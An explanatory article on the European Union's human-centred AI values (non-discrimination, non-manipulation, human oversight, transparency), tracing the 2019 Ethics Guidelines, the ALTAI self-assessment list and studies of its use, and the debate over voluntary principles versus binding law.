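# Human-centred AI in Europe: the shared values of non-discrimination, non-manipulation, human oversight and transparency

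## What the European value set contains and where it comes from

Human-centred AI is the European Union's name for artificial intelligence that works as a tool for people, serving their well-being and respecting their rights. The European Commission has used the phrase (spelled "human-centric") since 2018, usually alongside "trustworthy AI", which a Commission expert group defined in 2019 as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Both terms rest on a set of values, four of which directly concern how a system affects the people who use it or live with its results: non-discrimination, non-manipulation, human oversight and transparency.

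A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants could violate each of these four values. The model discriminates if it gives people lower scores for their ethnic origin, perhaps through a proxy such as their postcode. The bank lacks transparency if applicants never learn that a machine scored them or why they were rejected. Human oversight depends on whether a loan officer can question the score and overrule it. If the bank's app detects when a customer is short of money and pushes an expensive loan at that moment, the bank may be manipulating the customer.

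### What the Commission means by human-centred

The European Commission's strategy of 25 April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, aimed to raise investment in AI and speed its uptake, prepare for changes in work, and secure an ethical and legal framework. Much of it is industrial policy. The Commission estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4 to €3.2 billion in Europe, against at least €12.1 billion in North America, and wanted public and private spending together to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. The word "human-centric" appears in a passage on retraining workers whose jobs automation will change or remove, where it concerns employment more than software design.

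The phrase got its general meaning a year later, in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). There, AI is valuable only as "a tool that has to serve people", and its purpose is human well-being. Applications should add to people's abilities rather than replace them, and should deserve the public's trust.

An idea that broad excludes very little, since any company can say that its product serves human well-being. The Commission made it more specific by tying it to EU law. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the Union's founding values: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of minorities. It also describes the member states as sharing a society characterised by pluralism, tolerance, justice, solidarity, non-discrimination and equality between women and men. The Charter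 of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) gathers personal, political, economic and social rights into a single text. It mainly binds the Union and its member states, so most of it applies to private companies, such as banks and software firms, only through further legislation or the companies' own voluntary commitments.

Of the four values, Article 2 mentions only non-discrimination. Human oversight and transparency had some basis in the General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. The European Commission noted that this law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. When a machine does make such a decision, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the 2018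 strategy, consumers should also know whether they are talking to a machine, how to reach a human, and how to have a decision checked or corrected.

The Commission also had a commercial reason for promoting these values. It called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" that would give European companies an advantage by building a brand known for safe products. It offered no evidence that buyers choose on that basis. The claim matters to the later history because the values would hardly need enforcing unless following them cost companies money.

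The meaning of "human-centric" has remained loose. The European Commission's *AI Excellence*, a web page with news from as late as April 2026, calls for AI that is "human-centric, sustainable, secure, inclusive and trustworthy", although the first adjective already covers some of the others. Anyone who wants to know what human-centred AI requires of a particular system has to consult the experts' text.

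### The 2019 Guidelines, level by level

In June 2018 the Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group) and asked it for two documents, one on ethics and one on policy and investment. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Its 52 members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. They included ethicists, lawyers, engineers, companies, and organisations representing workers and consumers. Lists of AI principles were already multiplying, and the group's job was to turn principles into steps that a developer could take. Smuha writes that the group wanted to keep a voluntary text from becoming "an empty PR-exercise".

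The result, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of 8 April 2019 (the 2019 Guidelines), starts with the three components of trustworthy AI and becomes more concrete from there. Trustworthy AI should be lawful, complying with all the rules that apply to it. It should be ethical, because law can lag behind technology or fall short of what people owe each other. It should also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a well-meant system that fails can still hurt someone. The Guidelines take the law as given and focus their advice on the other two components.

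The level below the components consists of four principles, which the group drew from the Charter and international human rights law. Respect for human autonomy means that people who deal with AI keep the power to decide for themselves. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm, with special care for vulnerable people. Fairness covers both outcomes (a just distribution of benefits and burdens, freedom from unfair bias) and procedure (the chance to contest a decision and get redress). Explicability means that those affected can learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, how it reached its decision.

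From the principles the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official summary page, sets out briefly:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices, and humans keep proper control over the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
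- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and looks after the quality of its data and access to them.
- Transparency: people can trace what the system did, get an explanation suited to them, and know that they are dealing with AI.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, people with disabilities can use it, and those it affects have a say.
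- Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers effects on society, future generations and other living beings.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system, auditors can examine it, and people whom it harms can get redress.

The bottom level is a list of questions for each requirement. The expert group revised the list after a trial and reissued it in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire. The requirements apply to every AI system, but more strictly to some than to others. The Commission gives the example of a program that might suggest an unsuitable book, which needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer.

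The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives a worked example of how to get from a treaty to a question on a checklist. It starts with the right to human dignity, which recognises that every person has worth simply by being human. The group derived the principle of autonomy from this right, reasoning that because people have worth, they should be free to make choices about their own lives. Autonomy requires informed consent, which means people must have enough information to choose. The group borrowed the method from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who separates specifying a value (saying what it means in a given setting) from operationalising it (turning that meaning into something a designer can build).

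Each step in that example is plausible, but none is logically necessary. Someone could accept human dignity and still think that consent is a poor way to protect it online, and the draft concedes that people now click their consent "without consideration". The group also admitted that the chain only looks linear, since values often come before the rights that express them. The Charter therefore gives the requirements a legal basis but does not settle what they involve, and most disputes about the four values are over those intermediate steps.

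### From draft to final text

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018. The draft's principles came largely from the AI4People project, whose findings Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls, Monica Beltrametti and colleagues published in 2018 as *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*. Floridi, a philosopher of information, also belonged to the expert group. The project compared nine principles from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a body that advises the Commission, with 36 others from documents such as the Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration. Nearly all fitted under the four headings that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made standard in medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice.

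Floridi and colleagues added explicability as a fifth principle. It combines two questions, how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works, and they argued that the other four principles depend on the answers. People need some grasp of what a system does to judge whether it does good or harm, and they need to know how it would act to decide sensibly whether to hand it a decision. Justice requires someone to hold to account when things go wrong. They also used autonomy to mean that people should keep the power to choose which decisions they delegate, and to take a decision back.

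The draft went out for six weeks of public consultation, and 511 organisations and individuals commented. Some wanted a different foundation altogether. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research programme's task force on big data titled their response *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. According to Smuha, most of the feedback was friendlier, though commenters disagreed on several points, including whether the tone was too negative or too optimistic about AI.

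The experts were most sharply divided over long-term risks. The draft mentioned artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The experts wrote in the draft that they had not agreed on how far these raised concerns, and asked the public for help. Smuha reports that the public divided along the same lines.

The draft had two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and treated obedience to the law as part of the first, while the final text makes lawfulness a separate component. The group also reduced the five principles to four by dropping beneficence, and changed non-maleficence to prevention of harm and justice to fairness. It moved the list of critical concerns, which includes covert AI and autonomous weapons, from the end of the first chapter to the end of the document.

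The group reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined human oversight with respect for human autonomy, robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and non-discrimination with "design for all", the draft's term for accessibility. Accountability and transparency remained separate requirements. The group also added societal and environmental well-being, which included some of what beneficence had covered. It is hard to tell which changes resulted from the 511 comments, because the group also took advice from member states in January 2019 and its members kept arguing among themselves.

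The loss of beneficence matters to some extent, because a duty to do good requires a developer to show that a system is worth having, whereas a duty to prevent harm requires only that it leave nobody worse off. Floridi and colleagues had gone further, arguing that an ethical framework should also guard against the underuse of AI, where fear or ignorance keeps a society from benefits it could have had. The Guidelines include the benefits of AI as a general aim and a list of opportunities, but most of their detail concerns safeguards.

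### The place of the four values

Non-discrimination, human oversight and transparency are requirements or parts of requirements. Non-manipulation is neither, but it follows from the principle of autonomy and from the human agency part of the first requirement.

| Value | Plain definition | Place among the seven requirements | Principle behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The system does not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of traits such as ethnic origin, sex, age or disability | Part of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
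| Non-manipulation | The system does not steer people's choices by deceiving them or getting round their own judgement | No heading of its own; falls under human agency | Respect for human autonomy |
| Human oversight | A person can understand, check, override or stop the system | Part of human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy |
| Transparency | People can find out that AI is in use, what it can and cannot do, and how it reached a result | A requirement in full | Explicability |

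Non-discrimination, as the expert group used the term in its draft, is narrower than equality. Equality calls for the same treatment of all people whatever their situation, while non-discrimination permits distinctions between unlike situations if they are objectively justified. A lender may turn down an applicant for having no income, but not for having foreign parents. Union law also distinguishes direct discrimination, in which someone treats a person worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. AI makes it easy to commit the indirect kind by accident, since a model trained on past decisions will repeat the patterns in them. The expert group thought that every data set contains bias, and that developers must be able to "prune" it away before or during training. The value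 therefore depends heavily on a confident assumption about engineering.

The European Commission distinguished three forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the Commission considered "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during design and then monitor the system as it runs. A human in command considers the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and decides whether and when to use it. At a bank, for example, a loan officer who reads each score is in the loop, while a director who decides against automated scoring for mortgages is in command and may never see an application. A claim that a system is "under human oversight" therefore means little unless it specifies who oversees the system and at what point.

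Transparency has three parts in the final text, which Smuha lists as traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means keeping records of the data, the method and the decisions, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened. Explainability means giving reasons that suit the person who receives them, because an engineer and a rejected applicant need different explanations. Communication covers telling people that they are dealing with AI and being honest about its limits. The experts also asked for openness about the business model, meaning why an organisation uses the system and how far the system shapes its decisions. A bank could do well on one part and badly on another, for instance by keeping flawless records but not explaining its decisions to applicants.

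The experts' draft addresses manipulation in several places. It interprets the freedom of the individual as protection from coercion, surveillance, deception and manipulation. Under respect for autonomy, it warns that extreme personalisation may steer people by "manipulative 'nudging'". A nudge changes how a choice is presented to make one option likelier without forbidding the others. The experts proposed that a system built to help a user should promote that user's own preferences and respect limits on how far it may intervene. Elsewhere they wrote that people must always be able to know whether they are dealing with a machine, since those who control AI could otherwise manipulate others on an unprecedented scale. The final text keeps the point in its principle of autonomy, under which AI should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate anyone.

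Because manipulation has no heading of its own, an organisation working through the seven requirements will find discrimination and transparency named, but will reach manipulation only if it thinks hard about what agency means. The qualifier "unjustifiably" also leaves open that some steering may be acceptable, and the Guidelines give no test for deciding when. Legislators later judged manipulation serious enough to prohibit certain manipulative practices outright in the AI Act, the Union's binding law on AI.

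### Human control as an aim of design

Computer scientists who study how people use machines have their own understanding of "human-centred". The best-known advocate of applying it to AI is Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who set out a framework in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and later in a book of the same name. He argued against an older view of automation as a single scale, on which more automation means less human control. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human.

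Shneiderman plotted the degree of automation and the degree of human control on two separate axes instead of on a single line. A mousetrap is low on both. A piano has little automation and gives the player much control, while an airbag is highly automated and allows little control because it must act faster than any person could. His favourite example of a design that is high on both is the digital camera. It sets focus and exposure and steadies the picture, while the photographer composes the shot, sees a preview, overrides wrong settings and deletes failed pictures. Shneiderman argued that designers should aim for high levels of both in most consequential uses. He also warned against going too far along either axis, and cited the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system pushed the nose down against its pilots' efforts, as a case of too much automation with too little human control.

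The Commission's texts stay closer to the single scale. Under its 2019 communication, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance that system needs. The Commission thus makes up for lost control by other means, whereas Shneiderman would have designers rework the system. His approach is more hopeful and gives engineers something practical to do, but it rests on favourable examples. A photographer sees at once whether a picture is blurred, but a loan officer can't tell by looking at a credit score whether it is right. The officer may not find out for years, if ever, because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

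Shneiderman and the Commission also differ in whom they want to protect. Shneiderman is mainly concerned with the user, although he also called for audits, a culture of safety and independent oversight. The Commission is just as often concerned with people who never use the system. In the loan case, an excellent interface gives the officer more control but does not by itself protect the applicant, who depends on rights to an explanation, equal treatment and a review of the decision. Floridi and colleagues are closer to the Commission because their principles cover everyone a system affects. But they started from medical ethics and arrived at a framework for a good society, while the Commission started from a treaty and needed something it could apply across a single market.

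### Three views on putting the values into effect

The 2019 Guidelines were not legally binding. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* that the Commission, when it endorsed the seven requirements, gave itself a year to see whether companies would follow them or whether regulation was necessary. One view is that voluntary principles and self-assessment work best, because the people who build and use a system know its setting and can adapt the assessment questions to it. Another is that the values protect people only when binding law turns them into duties enforced by regulators and penalties. A more recent view is that there should be a law, but with lighter duties and later deadlines, so that companies can comply without giving up useful products.

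## The case for voluntary principles and self-assessment

The people who build an AI system know things about it that an outside inspector would need weeks to find out, such as where the training data came from and which cases it tends to get wrong. Staff who work with it every day know what happens when they disagree with its output. Supporters of self-assessment want organisations to use this knowledge early, while the design is still easy to change. They think good questions will uncover this knowledge better than an inspection would.

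Self-assessment questions can also cover harms that the law permits. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of ALTAI, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) imagine a social network that complies with the law and has dealt with bias in its software, yet profits from a bubble of content that damages its users' mental health. Both a lawyer and an engineer looking for faults would approve the product. ALTAI includes a question about addictive behaviour, which would at least alert the service's designers to the harm.

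Law is also slow. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that web cookies date from 1994, while the General Data Protection Regulation took effect only in 2018. Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the expert group when it finished ALTAI, writes in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) that in a crisis, principles may be the only tool officials have ready, even if they are a poor one.

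Sectors can also adapt a list to their own work. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* pairs ALTAI's requirements with evidence that a clinical AI project could produce. For human oversight, this evidence includes displays of the model's confidence, a way for clinicians to overrule it, and rules for referring doubtful cases. The AI Act leaves room for such efforts, since its preamble encourages providers to adopt further requirements inspired by the 2019 Guidelines, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes.

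### How the pilot changed the list

The first version of the list appeared in the third chapter of the 2019 Guidelines. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot from 26 June to 1 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Participants could fill in one of two surveys, for technical and non-technical people, or post comments on the European AI Alliance, a discussion platform with over 4,000 members. The group also interviewed 50 selected companies, and according to Stix, each interview took a full day. She considers this unusual, because most groups that write AI principles ask for comments before they start, if they ask at all.

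The comments concerned feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules. On the tool's home page, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI lists the changes that followed. The group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and cut back on ambiguous adjectives. It added jumps, so that the answer to one question determines which question comes next. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, which matters because a firm could otherwise confuse the two.

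A voluntary list can change quickly if someone takes on the job of revising it. A group of experts with a mandate to work on the list revised it in 15 months, from April 2019 to July 2020. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in spring 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The expert group has since disbanded, however, and researchers who tested ALTAI in 2026 still used the 2020 version.

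### From the first question to the chart

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, recommends that a mixed team fill in the list. The team might include designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal staff, managers and the front-line employees who will use the system. They should seek outside help with any question they can't answer. The expert group also wants the team to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before starting the list.

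The list has seven sections, one for each requirement. *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022) counts more than a hundred questions, while *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* counts 63, apparently because it numbers follow-up questions as parts of the main ones. A main question usually establishes a feature or a risk, and the follow-ups cover what the organisation has done about it. For example, a team that thinks users might rely on the system too much must then say whether it has procedures to prevent that.

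A team led by Barry O'Sullivan at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork turned the list into a web tool. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, questions on a white background are for describing the system, answers to blue questions feed into recommendations, and red text marks where an organisation rates its own compliance. Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues report in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (2023) that this rating comes at the end of each section, on a scale from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate").

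At the end, the organisation receives a list of recommendations and a spider chart of its self-assessed adherence to the seven requirements. Both are confidential. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements, and accepts no liability for losses from relying on ALTAI.

The makers of the tool have not published how each answer affects the chart, and some results look odd. The developers described in *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) scored lowest on human agency and societal well-being, yet the tool gave them no recommendations on either. In the three health projects that Rajamäki and colleagues studied, technical robustness scored lowest, but two of the three received no advice about it. Judging by the colour code, the likely explanation is that the chart comes mainly from the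 red ratings and the advice from the blue answers, so the two can disagree.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose 300 people, half of them women, apply to a retailer for a manager's job. The retailer's data team has trained a model on ten years of the company's hiring records, and the model ranks the applicants. A recruiter looks at the top 20 and decides whom to interview. A chatbot on the application site answers questions and reminds people to finish their forms. In ALTAI's vocabulary, the recruiter is a "user" and the applicants are "subjects", people whom the system affects.

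The table lists some of the questions relevant to the four values, several of them shortened, with answers such a firm might write.

| Value | ALTAI question | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" | No. The team checked that the model was equally accurate for men and women |
| Non-discrimination | Did you consult the affected communities about the definition? | No |
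| Non-discrimination | Could the outcomes affect some groups disproportionately? | Perhaps. People with career breaks rank lower |
| Non-manipulation | Do people know that they are interacting with an AI system? | Yes. The chatbot introduces itself as automated |
| Non-manipulation | Does the system risk manipulating user behaviour? If so, what have you done about it? | No. It only ranks people |
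| Human oversight | Is there a human in the loop, on the loop or in command? | In the loop. A recruiter chooses from the ranking |
| Human oversight | Have the overseers had specific training in oversight? | They watched a one-hour demonstration |
| Transparency | Can you trace which data led to a recommendation? | Yes. The firm keeps logs for two years |
| Transparency | "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" | Yes. Recruiters see the factors that counted most |

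The exercise has already helped with non-discrimination by showing the data team that it adopted a definition of fairness without deliberately choosing one, and that it should talk to people who might lose out. The web tool may then recommend that the team "establish mechanisms to ensure fairness", advice that Gavornik and colleagues cite as too general to act on. Suppose the team now counts the shortlist and finds 12 men and 8 women. The assessment list sets no threshold for an unacceptable gap and gives no guidance on which definition of fairness suits hiring. The firm must also decide whether to stop using the model while it investigates.

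The answer on manipulation shows a weakness of branching questions, which can only prompt reflection about risks that someone in the room recognises. The chatbot's reminders falsely tell applicants that interview places are filling fast, but nobody on the team thinks of a reminder as manipulation. They therefore answer no and skip the follow-up about countermeasures. Someone from customer service might have raised the problem, which is a good reason to follow the expert group's advice on mixed teams.

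The answer on oversight is accurate but incomplete. The recruiter could scroll down to the 21st applicant, so a person can intervene in every case. In practice, 280 people may be rejected without anyone reading their applications. The questions cover training, monitoring and a way to stop the system, but not how often the overseer changes a result.

The introduction to the transparency section states that people affected by a decision must receive an explanation they can understand, so that they can contest it. But the questions that follow concern explanations to users. The retailer can truthfully answer yes because it explains the ranking to its recruiters, while rejected applicants get no reasons. A team may miss this gap if it works through the questions quickly without reading the introduction carefully.

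After a day's work, the retailer has identified several problems it had not discussed before, but does not know which to fix first.

### From general advice to a plan

Gavornik and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava met the same difficulty when they led assessments for AI teams. They propose keeping ALTAI as the core of the process and adding three steps. First, an organisation lists everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly, and sorts them by how much the system could help or harm them and how aware they are of that. Next, it maps how data move through the system. Finally, it enters each risk in a table, scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and names a countermeasure.

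The position paper uses a facial recognition system as its example. The risk that people have no alternative to being identified scores 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and the proposed remedy is a separate entrance for those who prefer conventional access. The risk that operators trust the system too much scores 4 and 3, and the remedy is a course on the cases it handles badly. For the retailer, the proposal's first step would have put rejected applicants on the list of people to consider, and the second would have prompted it to ask who made the hiring decisions in its old records. The paper draws on the institute's own experience and does not compare teams that took the extra steps with teams that did not.

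Other users of ALTAI have had similar trouble with its advice. Rajamäki and colleagues studied projects that used AI to detect falls, guide physical exercises and monitor the health of older people. The projects received 43 recommendations on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness alone. The participants found the tool easy to use but the advice long, repetitive and hard to apply, so the researchers worked with them to write a simpler list.

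In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) describe a training course they built around ALTAI's requirements and tried in eleven sessions with ethics reviewers, engineers, students and policymakers. Some participants wanted to adopt dozens of measures at once, so the trainers typically allow no more than eight and ask for reasons. They also encourage open argument, to answer the criticism that checklists reduce ethics to box-ticking. This may well work, but the trainers did not measure what participants learned.

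None of these additions sets a threshold. Radclyffe and colleagues complain that ALTAI takes no account of risk, although a program that allocates aircraft seats needs less control than one that flies the aircraft. ALTAI also does not distinguish a start-up from a multinational, and they fear that a young company with modest but adequate safeguards will get a chart showing poor results and give up on the assessment.

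Defenders can reply that a list for every kind of AI could not contain sensible thresholds, because the tolerable error rate depends on what the system does. That seems right, so adapting the list to each sector is essential. But in a voluntary system each firm also sets its own threshold, and it has an interest in choosing one it already meets. Radclyffe and colleagues would rather let firms compare themselves with their peers, as credit ratings and car safety ratings do. This could create useful pressure, but only if a score means the same thing whoever assigns it.

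### Four assessments of one recommender

In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (2026), Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud tested whether people who assess the same system reach similar results. The system was a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought ready-made. The three specialise in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They agreed on what to assess, practised on the section about human agency and discussed their difficulties. Each then completed the whole ALTAI list alone. A senior manager and a senior technical specialist from the marketplace filled it in together.

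The results differed widely. On transparency, one researcher's assessment came out at zero, the other two at around 3, and the company's own at about 4. The researchers' scores for fairness ranged from zero to about 3. The four assessments were closest on technical robustness, where all the scores were fairly low. The tool has no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess where they lacked information, which explains some of the spread.

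The study covers one component and four assessments, so it can't show how much ALTAI scores vary in general. The researchers also could not separate the effects of missing information, ambiguous questions and differing values. Even so, the results undermine comparisons between firms based on their charts. Three researchers who had practised together could not agree in their assessments of one recommender, so a difference between two companies' scores may only reflect who filled in the form.

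Tokas and colleagues defend the list on other grounds. They think teams should use the charts to start a discussion, because the charts show where people disagree or lack information. Better documents can settle some disagreements, and teams can at least record the ones that come from values. Prégent and Grinbaum saw a similar pattern in their training sessions, where participants with a legal background went quickly to privacy and non-discrimination, while many engineers started with robustness and safety. Lawyers and engineers would therefore probably produce different charts, and a mixed team would notice more than either group alone.

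The company was less impressed. Asked whether the analysis had helped it evaluate the recommender, it answered "Very little useful", since the questions seemed to be for firms that develop their own algorithms. It found the list very thorough, but some of the advice, such as providing a stop button, suited an online shop badly. The researchers said that the process had improved their understanding of trustworthiness, but because understanding such things is their job, the company's lukewarm reply is better evidence of whether self-assessment makes companies reflect.

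### When the organisation does not know its own system

The marketplace could not answer several questions. Its technical lead explained that "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products", and even senior staff did not know how the recommender worked internally. This weakens the best argument for self-assessment, that organisations know their own systems, because many know only how they use a system that someone else built.

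Interviews from Ireland and the UK suggest that the problem is common. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals whose employers use AI in their core business, in structured sessions of an hour each. Ten spoke of having to place blind faith in other companies' compliance, and 11 of relying too much on good faith and assumptions. Eight complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI, although ALTAI had been free online for years. They may not have heard of it or may have thought it inadequate. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and included no machine learning engineers, so the numbers indicate what worries people in such jobs but are not estimates for industry as a whole.

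A procurement officer who cannot answer the questions on the list could put them to the supplier before signing a contract, and Tokas and colleagues recommend involving developers where possible. A large customer might get the missing information, but a small one has little to bargain with, and a voluntary list gives it no right to see anything. If the retailer in the example had bought its ranking tool, it might never have learned that the model reproduced ten years of someone else's hiring decisions.

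### Reasons to be candid

Even an organisation that knows its system well may prefer not to record the system's flaws. Radclyffe and colleagues compare self-assessment to marking one's own homework and want independent auditors to supplement it. Critics of voluntary ethics go further and call such exercises ethics washing.

Some published assessments do look generous. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes a program that estimates people's age from dental X-rays. The program scored lowest on human agency, at 3.66, and on societal and environmental well-being, at 3.75. Its developers responded to the first score by adding a disclaimer that affirms their respect for human autonomy, but this does not give anyone more control over the program. For the environment, they mostly restated the need to measure and reduce the program's footprint.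 They decided that the other five requirements called for no changes, and the program may be as good as they think.

Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, put questions closely based on ALTAI to scientists in the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. After screening out people who did not work with AI that might affect others, they had 14 respondents. Ten said their system could not affect human agency or autonomy. Some who saw a risk passed responsibility to users, such as the clinicians who would make the final decision. One respondent without an ethics procedure wrote, "We are training a feed-forward neuronal network. No ethical concerns".

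These answers may be honest. Much of the work was basic research, and several respondents pointed out that its effects would depend on later applications. The respondents also filled in the survey individually, whereas ALTAI is meant for a team. A colleague might have challenged the claim that a neural network raises no concerns. Still, the survey shows how easily a busy expert can get through the questions without much reflection.

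When a self-assessment is confidential, outsiders cannot check the answers, but the organisation has less reason to flatter itself. The Norwegian company gave itself low marks on five of the seven requirements when it knew that the researchers would not name it. Radclyffe and colleagues see a further incentive to be honest, since a firm that has recorded a weakness can tell the public after a failure that it knew about the problem and was working on it. A lawyer might object that the same record proves the firm knowingly released a faulty product.

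Outside pressure can also make a voluntary list more effective. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, has included ALTAI in its guidance on ethics self-assessment, so applicants for funding have a reason to take it seriously. Most commercial developers face no such pressure. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 people, of whom 13 described a rush to adopt AI without proper attention to risk and six described a conflict between fairness and profit. Self-assessment works best for organisations that already want to know what is wrong, and these interviews give little reason to think that most firms do.

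### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some critics reject the aim of the exercise because they think the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense. Stahl and Leach quote a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. People are annoyed when a lift they rely on gets stuck, but they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, because they expected the friend to care about them or at least to take the promise seriously. These critics argue that an AI system has no goodwill or sense of obligation, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

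The phrase "trustworthy AI" may misdirect responsibility. An applicant who hears that the ranking tool is trustworthy may look for fairness in the software, when the people who chose it and decided how to use it are the ones who owe her an answer. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* points out that the 2019 Guidelines assume people can place trust in an AI system itself, which is not obvious. Stahl and Leach observe that "trustworthy AI" raises fewer objections than "ethical AI", a term that suggests a machine can be a moral agent. But they think "trustworthy AI" relies on an impoverished idea of trust and cuts short the debate about whether a technology is desirable.

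One reply is that the expert group meant trust in people. The introduction to ALTAI refers to trust that the "design, development and use" of AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust, and all three are things that people do. The group was not consistent, though, since in the same introduction it looks forward to AI "worthy of our individual and collective trust". Another reply is to accept a less demanding definition of trust. The one that Stahl and Leach quote mentions vulnerability and expectation but not goodwill, and a patient can be vulnerable to a heart monitor and expect it to sound an alarm. The dispute is then over whether the monitor counts as "another party", which the definition doesn't settle.

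The objection does little to weaken the questions themselves, because most of those about safeguards begin with "Did you" and so already concern an organisation's conduct. The objection is stronger against the chart, which presents trustworthiness as a measurable property of an AI system. If the critics are right, the applicant has to decide whether to trust the retailer. The retailer's self-assessment could help her decide only if the retailer chose to publish it, and even then she would have only the retailer's word that the answers were true.

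## The case for binding law

Under a voluntary scheme, nobody punishes the retailer if its self-assessment is false. Supporters of binding law want the rejected applicant to have a right against the retailer. That requires the retailer to have a duty that an authority can enforce. Some of the strongest supporters of binding law had helped write the voluntary 2019 Guidelines.

### How the red lines disappeared

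Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the expert group's 52 members. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online shop Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI that conceals what it is. Metzinger says that industry members then pressed to have the term removed. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

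Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account. She said that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group for large technology companies, had made sure the term was deleted. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so the story comes only from people who wanted to keep the term. The group's make-up lends it some support, since 26 of the members came from companies or their associations and only four were experts in ethics. But Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, also pressed for a cut, threatening to leave if the passage on long-term risks stayed in.

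The Guidelines kept all four subjects as "critical concerns". They also rule out some trade-offs, because human dignity cannot be balanced against other aims. But they dropped the list of uses that are always wrong. The developer of a citizen-scoring system could therefore go ahead after considering the concern and writing down the reasons for proceeding.

Metzinger (2019) called this "ethics washing", which he defined in a set of slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He accused both governments and companies of it, and wanted rules that were binding, enforceable and democratically made. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he added that good, robust AI only makes an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. On this view, improving AI does not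 remove the need to control the companies and governments that own it. Even so, he thought the Guidelines were better than anything the United States or China had produced.

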